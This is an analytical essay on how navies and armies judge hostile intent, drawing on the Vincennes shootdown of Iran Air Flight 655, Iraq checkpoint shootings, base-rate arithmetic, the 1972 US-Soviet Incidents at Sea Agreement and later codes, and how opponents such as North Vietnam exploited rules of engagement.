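A right of self-defense is little use to people who don't recognize an attack, as the Stark's crew found. To recognize one before the first shot, a captain has to infer hostile intent from an aircraft's course, speed and height, and from whether its pilot answers the radio.

The Department of Defense rules give commanders examples of hostile intent but no complete list. According to their appendix on space operations, its chart of indicators isn't a checklist, and an indicator may count alone or only in combination with others. Under the air rules, the commander should allow for the possibility that an aircraft's crew is lost, in distress, defecting or hijacked, or that the aircraft is a drone or a derelict with nobody flying it. Any of these aircraft could fly straight at a ship and ignore its calls, just as an attacker could.

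### The cues officers use

Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarizes several studies of how US Navy personnel judge aircraft. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defense jobs, on ships with the Aegis radar and weapons system. The researchers identified 18 cues, and participants typically used between 6 and 13 of them. The six that carried the most weight were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its transponder code, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a commercial air route, and radar emissions.

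Participants seemed to start by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and then compare each cue with what they expected of that type. When a cue didn't fit, they adjusted the threat rating but kept the guess. In about 36 percent of these cases, they offered an explanation for the mismatch. The researchers found no evidence that anyone changed their guess because of conflicting data. This method is fast and probably works well when the first guess is right, but an officer who guesses wrong may explain away the evidence that would correct the mistake.

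The researchers also wrote a program that rated aircraft by the same steps. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at 0.708, so they accounted for about half the variation in the participants' ratings. But a program that imitates officers will presumably imitate their mistakes too, and its agreement with them doesn't show how often either would be right about a real aircraft.

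### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, could compare what the crew that shot it down believed with what their ship recorded. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes his findings and comments from two senior officers who reviewed them.

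Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and one of the reviewers, wrote that after the Stark attack commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a warning that aircraft that failed to identify themselves could be at risk, but few airlines changed their routes.

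On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's radar detected the flight at 47 nautical miles. About three minutes later an operator picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the identification spread through the combat information center.

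The ship sent warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies but got no reply. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, Captain Will Rogers told his superior, an admiral, that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm the threat. At around 15 miles an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, and two missiles hit the airliner about 8 miles from the ship.

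All six of the heavily weighted cues were in play.

| Cue | What the crew had | What the inquiry established |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An airfield that Iranian fighters used | Correct, but ten civilian flights were due to leave there that day |
| Transponder | One reading of a code linked to F-14s | The airliner sent only a civilian code |
| Intelligence | Warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and F-14s newly based at Bandar Abbas | The warnings were real but did not concern this aircraft |
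| Altitude | Reports of a rapid descent | It climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit |
| Air route | 3 or 4 miles off the center line, and supposedly veering toward the ship | It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway |
| Radar emissions | None that identified it | None that identified it |

The false transponder reading may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had aimed the equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as the plane moved away. Atmospheric conditions were also extending the equipment's range that morning.

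The reported descent is harder to explain, because the operator's own console showed a climb. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty brought in suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. His air defense adviser had a readout that would have shown the climb at a glance, but he trusted the people reporting to him and passed their assessment on. Three other members of the watch supported the report of a descent, but it isn't clear that they reached that conclusion independently. If they got it from the operator, all four reports rested on a single observation.

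The errors also persisted after the engagement. The Pentagon first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted each of these claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Whether the mistakes mattered

Crowe thought the mistakes probably made no difference. Rogers was in a gunfight with the boats, and an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was closing on him and ignoring his warnings. An attacker could use a civilian code or hide in an airway, so correct readings would not have shown that the aircraft was harmless. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to link it to the boats "until proved otherwise", and said no such proof came.

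General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, also thought Rogers had made the right decision on the facts he had. But he believed the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and he issued a letter of censure to the air defense adviser. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

Crist has the better case on the altitude. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because one cue was missing, which suggests that a single cue could change his decision. An airliner could also hardly meet Crowe's standard of proof. Flight 655 was sending a civilian code, climbing, and flying along a commercial route, and an attacker could have imitated all of that. But evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. If, say, 99 percent of airliners and 30 percent of attackers send a civilian code, detecting that code cuts the odds of an attack to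 less than a third of what they were.

Correctly identifying an F-14 would not have shown whether its pilot intended to attack. Iran had no record of bombing ships with F-14s. It could have modified them to do so, but the pilot would have had to come within about two miles of the ship. Nobody had declared Iran's air force hostile, so Rogers needed evidence that this aircraft was about to attack. Much of his evidence was about what kind of aircraft it might be.

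### Testing a better display

The Navy responded with a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced crews in simulators made some of the same mistakes as the crew of the Vincennes. The simulator crews remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, confused track numbers, and kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the exercise despite new information.

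The researchers built a display to reduce how much officers had to remember. It plotted each aircraft's past movements and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. The refined design has an arrow showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, much as Crowe had suggested in 1988. Eight expert teams worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with an early version of the display and two without it. When they had the display, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts in the early and middle stages, but not in the late stages, and were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats.

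These results are encouraging about missed threats, but the study offers weaker evidence that the display reduces false alarms. Officers rated the evidence list highly as a way to avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft, but the measured gains were in spotting and responding to threats. The researchers also couldn't separate the effects of the display's different parts.

### Cars at checkpoints

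Soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys in Iraq had to make the same judgment about approaching cars, with far less equipment. On 14 June 2005, in Ramadi, a car approached a checkpoint at high speed and didn't slow down when a Marine gave hand signals. At about 100 meters, he fired at its front grille. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011), which draws on the military's logs, reports that the shots killed seven people, including two children.

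A driver may fail to stop for reasons a soldier can't see. Truthout's *Iraq Hundreds of Civilians Gunned Down at Checkpoints* reproduces a log about an old car with no working brakes. But the soldiers had good reason to be afraid. In Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Checkpoint Iraq*, a journalist who spent a day at a checkpoint in Anbar province describes hearing over the base radio that a suicide bomber had driven up to another checkpoint and killed two members of the same combat team.

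In early 2006, Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American general in Iraq, set out to reduce these shootings because, he argued, they created new insurgents. Shanker (2006) describes new guidelines on how soldiers should react and work by intelligence officers to identify signs of a bomber. Some unit commanders feared that their soldiers would hesitate when facing a real threat.

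By the military's count, civilian deaths then fell from an average of seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June, Macdonald (2006) reported for Reuters. The 2005 deaths came from about 4,000 incidents, according to Democracy Now!'s *350 Iraqi Civilians Killed at US Checkpoints in ‘05* (2006), which is about 77 incidents a week and one death for every 11 incidents. In mid-June 2006 there were about 50 incidents in a week, so at one death a week the ratio was about one in 50. Deaths therefore fell mostly because a smaller share of incidents ended in one, rather than because there were fewer incidents.

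Chiarelli told Shanker that his command and Iraqi officials had just defined what counted as an incident, so the figures being compared for the two years may not cover the same events. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* gives an average of one civilian killed or injured at checkpoints every day in 2006 and 2007. Unless most of those people were only injured, the low numbers of June 2006 didn't last.

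None of these figures includes the bombers who got through. Chiarelli said the measures would not increase the risk to his troops, but without a count of missed threats, nobody can tell whether soldiers had become better at distinguishing bombers from other drivers or just slower to shoot at any driver.

Better warnings could plausibly have reduced both errors by making intent easier to judge. Most harmless drivers who notice a warning will stop, so those who keep coming are more likely to be hostile. This inference fails when the other side doesn't notice the warning. Crowe faulted Flight 655's crew for not monitoring the international distress frequency. If he was right, Rogers could infer nothing about their intent from their silence. Obeying a warning can also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 a British Airways flight turned as an American warship directed and nearly hit another airliner.

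The Bureau counted 681 civilians and 120 insurgents killed in such incidents from 2004 to 2009, so about 15 percent of the dead were insurgents. The share of attackers among all the drivers who approached American troops was surely far lower, so the soldiers were probably doing much better than chance, even though most of the people they killed were civilians.

### When attackers are rare

Simple arithmetic shows how a good judge can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that a navy meets 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile, and that its officers catch 95 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.) They correctly flag 9.5 attackers on average. They also flag 5 percent of 9,990 harmless contacts, which is about 500. The share of alarms that are right is

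9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 2 percent.

When harmless contacts vastly outnumber attackers, even officers who judge 95 percent of contacts correctly will mistake more harmless contacts for attackers than there are real attackers. The Gulf had this imbalance in 1988. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in the week ending 13 July, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February.

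The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attackers are, which statisticians call the base rate. If one contact in 100 is hostile, the same officers are right in 16 percent of their alarms, and if one in 10 is, they are right in 68 percent. Crowe's defense of Rogers is in effect a claim about the base rate. An aircraft that takes off from Bandar Abbas during a gunfight, on a weekend when intelligence has warned of an attack, is much more likely to be hostile than the average aircraft over the Gulf. But nobody knew how much more likely, and a captain who overestimates it will be too ready to believe an alarm. Liebhaber and Feher repeat an earlier recommendation that displays show officers how typical an event is.

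A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If every flagged contact in the original example faces another test with the same error rates, about 9 attackers and 25 harmless contacts remain, and the alarms are right about 27 percent of the time. After a third test they are right about 87 percent of the time, but the tests together miss between one and two of the ten attackers. These gains require the tests' errors to be independent. If the second officer repeats what he heard from the first, as may have happened on the Vincennes, everyone becomes more confident in the alarms even though they are still right only 2 percent of the time.

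An alarm that is right 2 percent of the time is a perfectly good reason to call an aircraft on the radio. It is a terrible reason to fire a missile, and how sure a captain should be before he fires depends on the cost of each error. If he wants to minimize expected deaths, he should fire only when the probability of an attack exceeds

deaths from a false alarm ÷ (deaths from a false alarm + deaths from a missed threat).

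Suppose that wrongly firing on an aircraft would kill 290 people, the number aboard Flight 655, and wrongly holding fire would kill 37, the number of sailors who died on the Stark. A captain trying to minimize expected deaths would then fire only if the probability that the aircraft was hostile exceeded 89 percent. If he counted each of his own sailors as heavily as ten strangers, the threshold would fall to 44 percent. This calculation leaves out much, including the chance that the ship survives by shooting down the missile instead of the aircraft. The SROE set no such threshold, and no captain could work one out in a minute.

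### What would show that a threshold is well set

To measure how reliably its crews read hostile intent, a navy or army would need a record of every ambiguous contact, including those where nothing happened. Each entry should log what the crew saw, how likely they thought an attack was, what they did, and what the contact turned out to be. In Iraq, even the shootings went uncounted for years. According to Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006), officials had no way to say how many civilians earlier incidents had killed or injured.

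With such records, researchers could check whether contacts that crews rated as 80 percent likely to attack did so about 80 percent of the time. They could also check whether a change in the rules had reduced one error only by increasing the other. At checkpoints, they would count the civilians shot and the bombers who got through, per thousand cars, before and after the change. The comparison would be stronger if some units adopted the new procedure months before others.

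Real attackers are too rare to show how reliably crews can recognize hostile intent. Even if a fleet correctly identified all ten attackers it met, its rule could still miss one in four, because such a rule would produce ten successes in a row about 6 percent of the time. Simulators can supply more attackers, but sailors who expect one in every exercise will be quicker to decide that a contact is hostile. A fair test would need long, dull watches in which almost every contact is an airliner.

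Whoever approves the rules would also have to decide in advance how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one missed threat. Without that number, they could use the same record to justify loosening the rules after an attack like the one on the USS Stark, and tightening them after a mistaken shootdown like the one by the USS Vincennes.

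## Agreed signals between opposing navies

Captains misread intent partly because harmless behavior can look like an attack. Opposing navies can reduce this problem by agreeing in peacetime to avoid certain actions that look like the start of an attack, and by signaling to each other what they are doing. The United States and the Soviet Union did both under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

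### Mock attacks and collisions

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how the U.S. and Soviet navies harassed each other in the 1960s. Ships played chicken and deliberately bumped each other. Crews aimed weapons and targeting radar in mock attacks and shone searchlights at the other ship's bridge, while aircraft flew low over its decks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker as it tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea on the next pass, killing everyone on the plane.

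A captain cannot tell a convincing mock attack from a real one until somebody fires. Shooting at a mock attack may start a war, but a captain who has seen many of them may not respond to a real one. The crew of the USS Stark had similarly grown used to Iraqi flights.

The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in April 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), the U.S. Navy's instruction to its crews on following the resulting agreement. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

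### Barred conduct and special signals

The agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not launch objects or fire flares toward them in a dangerous way, shine lights on their bridges, or perform aerobatics over their ships. They must also keep clear of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may still follow and watch the other fleet if it stays far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so captains still have to judge what distance is safe. A 1973 protocol extended some of these protections to civilian ships.

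The bans make a violation more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one encounter in 10,000 is a real attack and that every attacker first aims its missile launchers. If crews also aim their launchers in one harmless encounter in ten, an aimed launcher means an attack about 0.1 percent of the time. If the agreement cuts harmless aiming to one encounter in 1,000, the figure rises to about 9 percent. A captain would still usually be wrong to fire on that evidence alone, but he would have much better reason to take it seriously. This also makes it more dangerous for a bored crew to break the ban, because the other captain has more reason to think an attack is coming.

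In 1974 the two navies adopted a table of special signals, which crews can send by flag, flashing light or radio. Crews begin with a code group to show that the signals come from this table rather than the ordinary international code. Over the radio, they call each other "U.S. warship" and "Russian warship", and may also speak plain English.

The US Department of Defense's standing rules refer to these signals in one situation, when US and Russian forces are searching for the same lost US government property. The rules require the US ships to hoist the agreement's signal for salvage operations as well as make the usual radio call. The passage mentions no special signal for any other navy. Using force to disrupt such a recovery can count as a hostile act, so it helps to make the US ships' purpose clear before anyone considers force. A Russian captain who has read the flags can't easily claim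 that he entered the operation by mistake, though he may still decide to interfere.

In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Soviet Navy interfered with a recovery operation by American and Japanese crews west of Sakhalin. The United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, on the message to the Soviets: "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out." Foley said the Soviets then stopped interfering.

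### The yearly meeting

After an incident, an American crew reports it by message so that the Navy can quickly raise it with the Russian naval attaché. A detailed written report follows within 15 working days. The Navy's instruction recommends video evidence, preferably with part of the crew's own ship in the foreground to give perspective. The conversations with the attaché are not diplomatic protests, and officers are told not to describe them that way. Once a year, officers from both navies meet to review the incidents.

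The naval historian Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the arrangement nearly broke down in 1980. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December. In April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Admiral Hayward, still the head of the Navy, considered postponing the May review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might then accuse the Americans of breaching the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

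In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had "worked very well." When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Soviets also complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

### How far incidents fell

Pedrozo gives the most specific figure, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, which he takes from an article by a retired American admiral. He also notes that no serious incident occurred during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean. But his claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" dangerous behavior is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents a year.

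Winkler's book on the subject has a longer list. Bogart's review of it, *Incidents at Sea*, counts more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, or about seven a year through 2016, when the book's coverage ends. Either incidents kept falling after 1974 or the two counts include different things.

The 1972 agreement may not explain the whole fall in incidents. US-Soviet relations were improving that year, which partly made the agreement possible, and American forces were leaving Vietnam. Governments also tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, which are usually followed by some improvement anyway. New international collision regulations can't explain the early drop, because they didn't take effect until 1977. The records may even understate the improvement, since crews had more reason to report an incident once there was a meeting at which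 to raise it.

The early 1980s are better evidence of the agreement's effect than its first two years, because Soviet crews still stopped some of their harassment after complaints even though US-Soviet relations were terrible. Much of the testimony comes from American officials with a stake in the agreement, but Lehman and Foley described specific changes in behavior.

A dispute about where ships could sail was harder to handle. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped USS Yorktown and USS Caron off Crimea. The American ships were in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea because the United States contested the Soviet demand that foreign warships get permission first. The agreement applies only beyond the territorial sea, and neither side had misunderstood the other's signals. The governments settled the dispute in 1989, when the Soviet Union accepted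 that warships may pass without notice or permission.

Admiral Crowe had already proposed a similar forum for confrontations on land and in territorial waters. His proposal led to a second agreement in June 1989, which covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, and interference with command networks.

### The Pacific code and the Chinese memoranda

In 2014, officers from more than 20 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) describes it as a non-binding technical document on how ships should communicate when they meet. The code covers navies but not coast guards or China's maritime militia, a force of fishing boats and other civilian vessels that also carries out tasks for the state.

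Vessels that the code doesn't cover often cause the trouble. In March 2009 a Chinese navy ship was present when five vessels confronted the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, but two cargo ships took the most dangerous actions. They tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. Two months later fishing boats came within 90 feet of another American surveillance ship. Pedrozo, a former Navy lawyer who had worked on policy toward China, concluded that a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't have prevented either incident. In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard crew pointed a laser at a Philippine coast guard vessel, and the code bound neither side's coast guard. A government can therefore use coast guard or civilian vessels to harass its neighbors without breaking the code or triggering their right to self-defense.

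A 1998 agreement between the United States and China commits their defense ministries to regular talks on safety at sea, and a November 2014 memorandum sets out rules of behavior for encounters between their ships and aircraft. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy, the two sides acknowledged the Pacific code in their rules. Anthony and colleagues write that the rules left out encounters between aircraft, but the two governments added an annex on those in September 2015.

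The annex to the memorandum did not stop close calls between Chinese and American aircraft. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter flew within about six meters of an American surveillance aircraft. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported far fewer after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November. The written rules stayed the same, so the political relationship probably explains more of that change than the memorandum does.

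A more basic problem is that China and the United States disagree about what foreign militaries may do off China's coast. China claims a right to forbid foreign military surveillance within its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from shore, while the United States says surveillance there is lawful. Washington and Moscow mostly agreed about the law of the sea because both wanted their fleets to be able to go everywhere. If an American survey ship signals to a Chinese frigate that it is surveying, the Chinese captain will understand the signal but still object to the surveying.

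Pedrozo opposed a full Incidents at Sea agreement with China for other reasons too. He feared that China would use the negotiations to push American surveillance farther from its coast, a reasonable worry given the Soviet demand for a minimum distance. His argument that an agreement would flatter a second-rate navy is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and has since commissioned three.

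### Drones and missed meetings

The old agreements don't clearly cover unmanned craft. The 1972 text defines aircraft as manned and defines a warship partly by its crew, so a drone crew ashore could argue that the rules don't apply to their aircraft. In March 2023, according to the American military, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the two aircraft had touched.

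In May 2021, Britain and Russia tried to fix part of this by signing amendments to their own 1986 agreement. The *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2021) deletes the word "manned" and would also require their ships to make radio contact when they come within about two nautical miles of each other by day or three at night. The changes were not yet in force when Britain published them that June, and Russia invaded Ukraine eight months later.

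Deleting a word doesn't enable a drone to read flags, so someone has to watch its cameras or monitor the radio, perhaps from hundreds of miles away, over a link that may fail. Drones also change the consequences of a mistake. Wrongly shooting one down kills no one, so a captain who counts only deaths should fire at the slightest suspicion. Governments may reasonably want him to be more careful, because the drone's owner may retaliate.

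The American and Russian navies kept meeting after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records a meeting in Moscow in June 2016, and others followed in 2018 and 2019. The navies did not meet in 2020, which the U.S. Navy attributed to the pandemic. The last review on record took place in Moscow in May 2021. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). It isn't clear whether the navies have resumed their review.

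China called off its maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024, and the two sides met again in Hawaii in November 2025. Cifrino's 1980 advice seems relevant here, because canceling the talks removes a place to raise complaints when the two sides have the most to raise.

### When such agreements work

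The American and Soviet navies had several advantages that are hard to reproduce. Their own ships and aircraft were causing most of the incidents, so an agreement between the navies covered the people responsible. Both governments wanted freedom to sail, and the Soviet Navy also gained prestige from dealing with the Americans as an equal. Officers could admit a mistake in private without their governments having to defend it in public.

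Navies now find it harder to keep incidents private. In June 2021 Russian ships and aircraft confronted a British destroyer carrying journalists near Crimea. Anthony and colleagues point out that an agreement allowed the two countries to discuss the incident confidentially, but the journalists had already seen what happened. Electronic signals have also become less trustworthy. That same month somebody, reportedly Russia, broadcast false position data showing the destroyer sailing toward the naval base at Sevastopol while it was in another port.

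Historians could test the effect of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement better than anyone seems to have done by comparing American and British encounters with the Soviet fleet. Britain didn't sign its own version until 1986, so for fourteen years both navies met the same fleet, often in the same seas, but only the Americans had an agreement. If the agreement worked, mock attacks and close passes should have fallen faster for the Americans. Researchers would need to divide the incidents by the number of encounters, since a navy that met Soviet ships less often would also have fewer incidents. They should also separate the conduct the agreement barred from the conduct it didn't, since better relations would probably reduce both. If the agreement made Soviet captains more careful around everyone, though, the comparison would understate its effect.

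The British-Russian amendments call for crews to practice the signals by radio at every opportunity, even in port, and include a signal for announcing a drill. Navies should also test how well the signals work. They could record how long the other crew takes to reply and how often it understands the signal correctly, then repeat the drill at night, with a drone, and with a coast guard ship whose crew has never seen the signal table.

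## Opponents who learn the rules

The Incidents at Sea Agreement let each navy know what the other would regard as an attack. An opponent can also work out a force's rules by watching what the force shoots at and what it leaves alone, and may use that knowledge for purposes other than keeping the peace.

An opponent can exploit rules of engagement even when a captain always obeys them. Suppose a militia watches a destroyer for a month and concludes that its captain never fires on a boat more than 300 yards away. The militia can send boats to 310 yards every day until the crew is tired and an approaching boat no longer alarms anyone. If it knows the ship won't shell villages, it can keep its missiles in one. If it wants news coverage of the ship killing a fisherman, it knows roughly how close to send him.

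### The air rules in Vietnam

The best-documented case is Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968. President Johnson wanted to pressure the North without bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war, so the White House chose the important targets and put others off limits. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) describes restricted areas reaching 30 miles from Hanoi and 10 miles from the port of Haiphong, where every target needed White House approval. Within these, prohibited areas reached 10 miles from Hanoi and 4 miles from Haiphong, where approval was even less likely. A buffer zone 25 to 30 miles deep ran along the Chinese border.

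The rules for attacking surface-to-air missile batteries depended on where the battery was. Pilots could not attack one in a prohibited area. In the rest of the restricted area, they could attack a battery that was preparing to fire, unless it was in a populated place, in which case they had to wait until it fired. The missiles had a range of 17 nautical miles, so a battery just inside Hanoi's prohibited area could hit aircraft over much of the restricted area, and the pilots were not allowed to attack it.

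North Vietnam used these rules in several ways, according to Parks and to *The Rules of Defeat* (Drake, 1992), a thesis by an Air Force officer who flew in fighters.

| American rule | What North Vietnam did | Reason to think the rule was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| No strikes on missiles in populated places unless they were firing | Put batteries in and beside towns and villages | The sites seemed to suit the safety of the batteries better than the defense of valuable targets |
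| No strikes on dikes | Put anti-aircraft guns and fuel drums on them | It did this more as Washington kept insisting it would not bomb the dikes |
| No strikes in the sanctuaries without special approval | Kept trains there by day and raced them to the next sanctuary at night or in bad weather | Weak, because few American fighters could bomb in the dark anyway |
| No strikes on fighter bases until 1967 | Kept fighters at the end of the runway until American aircraft came into view | Parked fighters are easy targets when an enemy is free to bomb the runway |

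None of this proves that anyone in Hanoi had read the rules. Parks writes that the North Vietnamese "became aware" of the limit on populated places, but he gives no Vietnamese source. They probably didn't need a copy. Drake cites an American general who thought the enemy could tell from newspapers, public announcements and earlier raids what the Americans would bomb. The text of the rules stayed classified long after the war, so if North Vietnam did learn them, it did so despite the secrecy. Senator Barry Goldwater read declassified versions into the Congressional Record only in March 1985.

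Some of the rules it could have learned were stricter than White House policy. Washington had told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, and lower commanders, afraid of an incident, turned that into a ban.

The missiles did much of their damage indirectly. To avoid them, pilots came in at 12,000 to 15,000 feet instead of 25,000 to 30,000, which put them within range of the guns. Guns brought down more than three quarters of the American aircraft lost over the North in 1967 and 1968. By Drake's figures, North Vietnam had 700 anti-aircraft guns in 1965 and over 7,400 by March 1968, and its missile sites grew from 15 to 270 by the end of 1967. (Parks counts more than sixty sites by the end of 1965, so Drake's 15 presumably dates from earlier that year.)

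It is harder to say how much of this growth the rules caused. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* notes that North Vietnam concentrated its missiles in the Hanoi-Haiphong sanctuary, but most countries would defend their capital and main port first. Drake, who blames the rules for a great deal, concedes that they weren't the only reason the campaign failed.

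North Vietnam also used the dikes for propaganda, accusing the United States of bombing them to flood the Red River delta and taking foreign visitors to see the damage. According to Parks, photographs suggest that most of the visitors over several years saw the same dike. He thinks some of the damage was real but accidental, because missiles and fighters forced American pilots to drop their bombs early, and some of the bombs must have landed on dikes. Parks was defending American conduct, but if he is right, North Vietnam's own defenses helped cause the damage it cited as evidence.

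### Fighters without guns and boats that turn away

American troops in Afghanistan complained that Taliban fighters would shoot at them, drop their rifles and walk away as unarmed men. This tactic can work against any rule based on conduct, because a man who has stopped fighting and shows no sign of starting again is no longer committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent. The Marines' rules at Fallujah in 2004, which let them shoot anyone openly carrying a weapon, gave fighters a reason to hide their weapons.

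But guerrillas hid among civilians long before anyone wrote rules of engagement, and the tactic works against any enemy who has to tell fighters from farmers. The soldiers saw what the Taliban did and guessed why. Felter and Shapiro concede that limits on firepower protected the Taliban, but that doesn't show the Taliban had learned the rules either, since the limits could protect fighters who had never heard of them.

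Iranian crews have repeatedly rushed at American warships and then turned away. In January 2008, five Iranian boats ran at three US ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and some dropped white boxes into the water. The Americans held their fire. In May 2020, the US Navy warned mariners that it might treat armed vessels within 100 meters of its ships as a threat. In April 2021, Iranian boats came within about 70 yards of the patrol ship USS Firebolt, which fired warning shots. The notice didn't keep them away, perhaps because it didn't commit captains to any response and the Iranians had learned from years of such encounters that a captain would probably warn them first.

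Russia, China and Iran all do this on a larger scale, according to RAND, taking steps short of open war that both exploit and stretch American thresholds. Stretching them may be the more lasting problem, because each approach a ship tolerates makes the next one seem normal, and a captain who then opens fire at the usual distance will appear to have changed the rules. Civilian vessels, like the two that blocked the USNS Impeccable in 2009, make this easier because a captain has less reason to expect an attack from them. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar pattern on land, with repeated probes of the American alliance with South Korea that stay below the allies' threshold for retaliation.

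### Precise lines and vague ones

It might seem that the answer is to keep the opponent guessing. Suppose every captain fires on armed boats that come within 300 yards, and everybody knows it. Hostile crews will come to 310 yards and nobody will fire. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the distance is secret and differs between captains, with every value from 100 to 500 yards equally likely. A cautious crew will stay beyond 500 yards, which is an improvement. But a crew that wrongly believes no captain fires beyond 300 will still come to 310, and the chance that it meets a captain who fires is

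(500 − 310) ÷ 400 ≈ 48 percent.

The vague rule keeps careful opponents farther away and gets mistaken ones killed.

A related problem arises on a larger scale between states. The political scientist Dan Altman (2015) argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that states in a crisis look for ways to gain ground without openly attacking. They often use a fait accompli, in which one side takes something and leaves the other to decide whether to fight over it. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the usual example. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles and suffered one casualty.

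In his thesis, Altman collected every such land grab since 1918. (A later count, quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), found 112 up to 2016.) Two-thirds of those in the thesis targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries' main territories. He argues that gray areas attract land grabs because taking them is less likely to start a war.

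Most borders are presumably clear, yet most of the land grabs happened where they weren't, which is evidence against the idea that precise lines invite trouble. But a border is often ambiguous because two countries want the same land, and they might have fought over it even if the border had been clear.

A clear line can still show an opponent how to get around it. In the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, the line that mattered was firing first, and each side pressed the other hard without crossing it. Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western part of the city, and the Western powers flew supplies in over the blockade.

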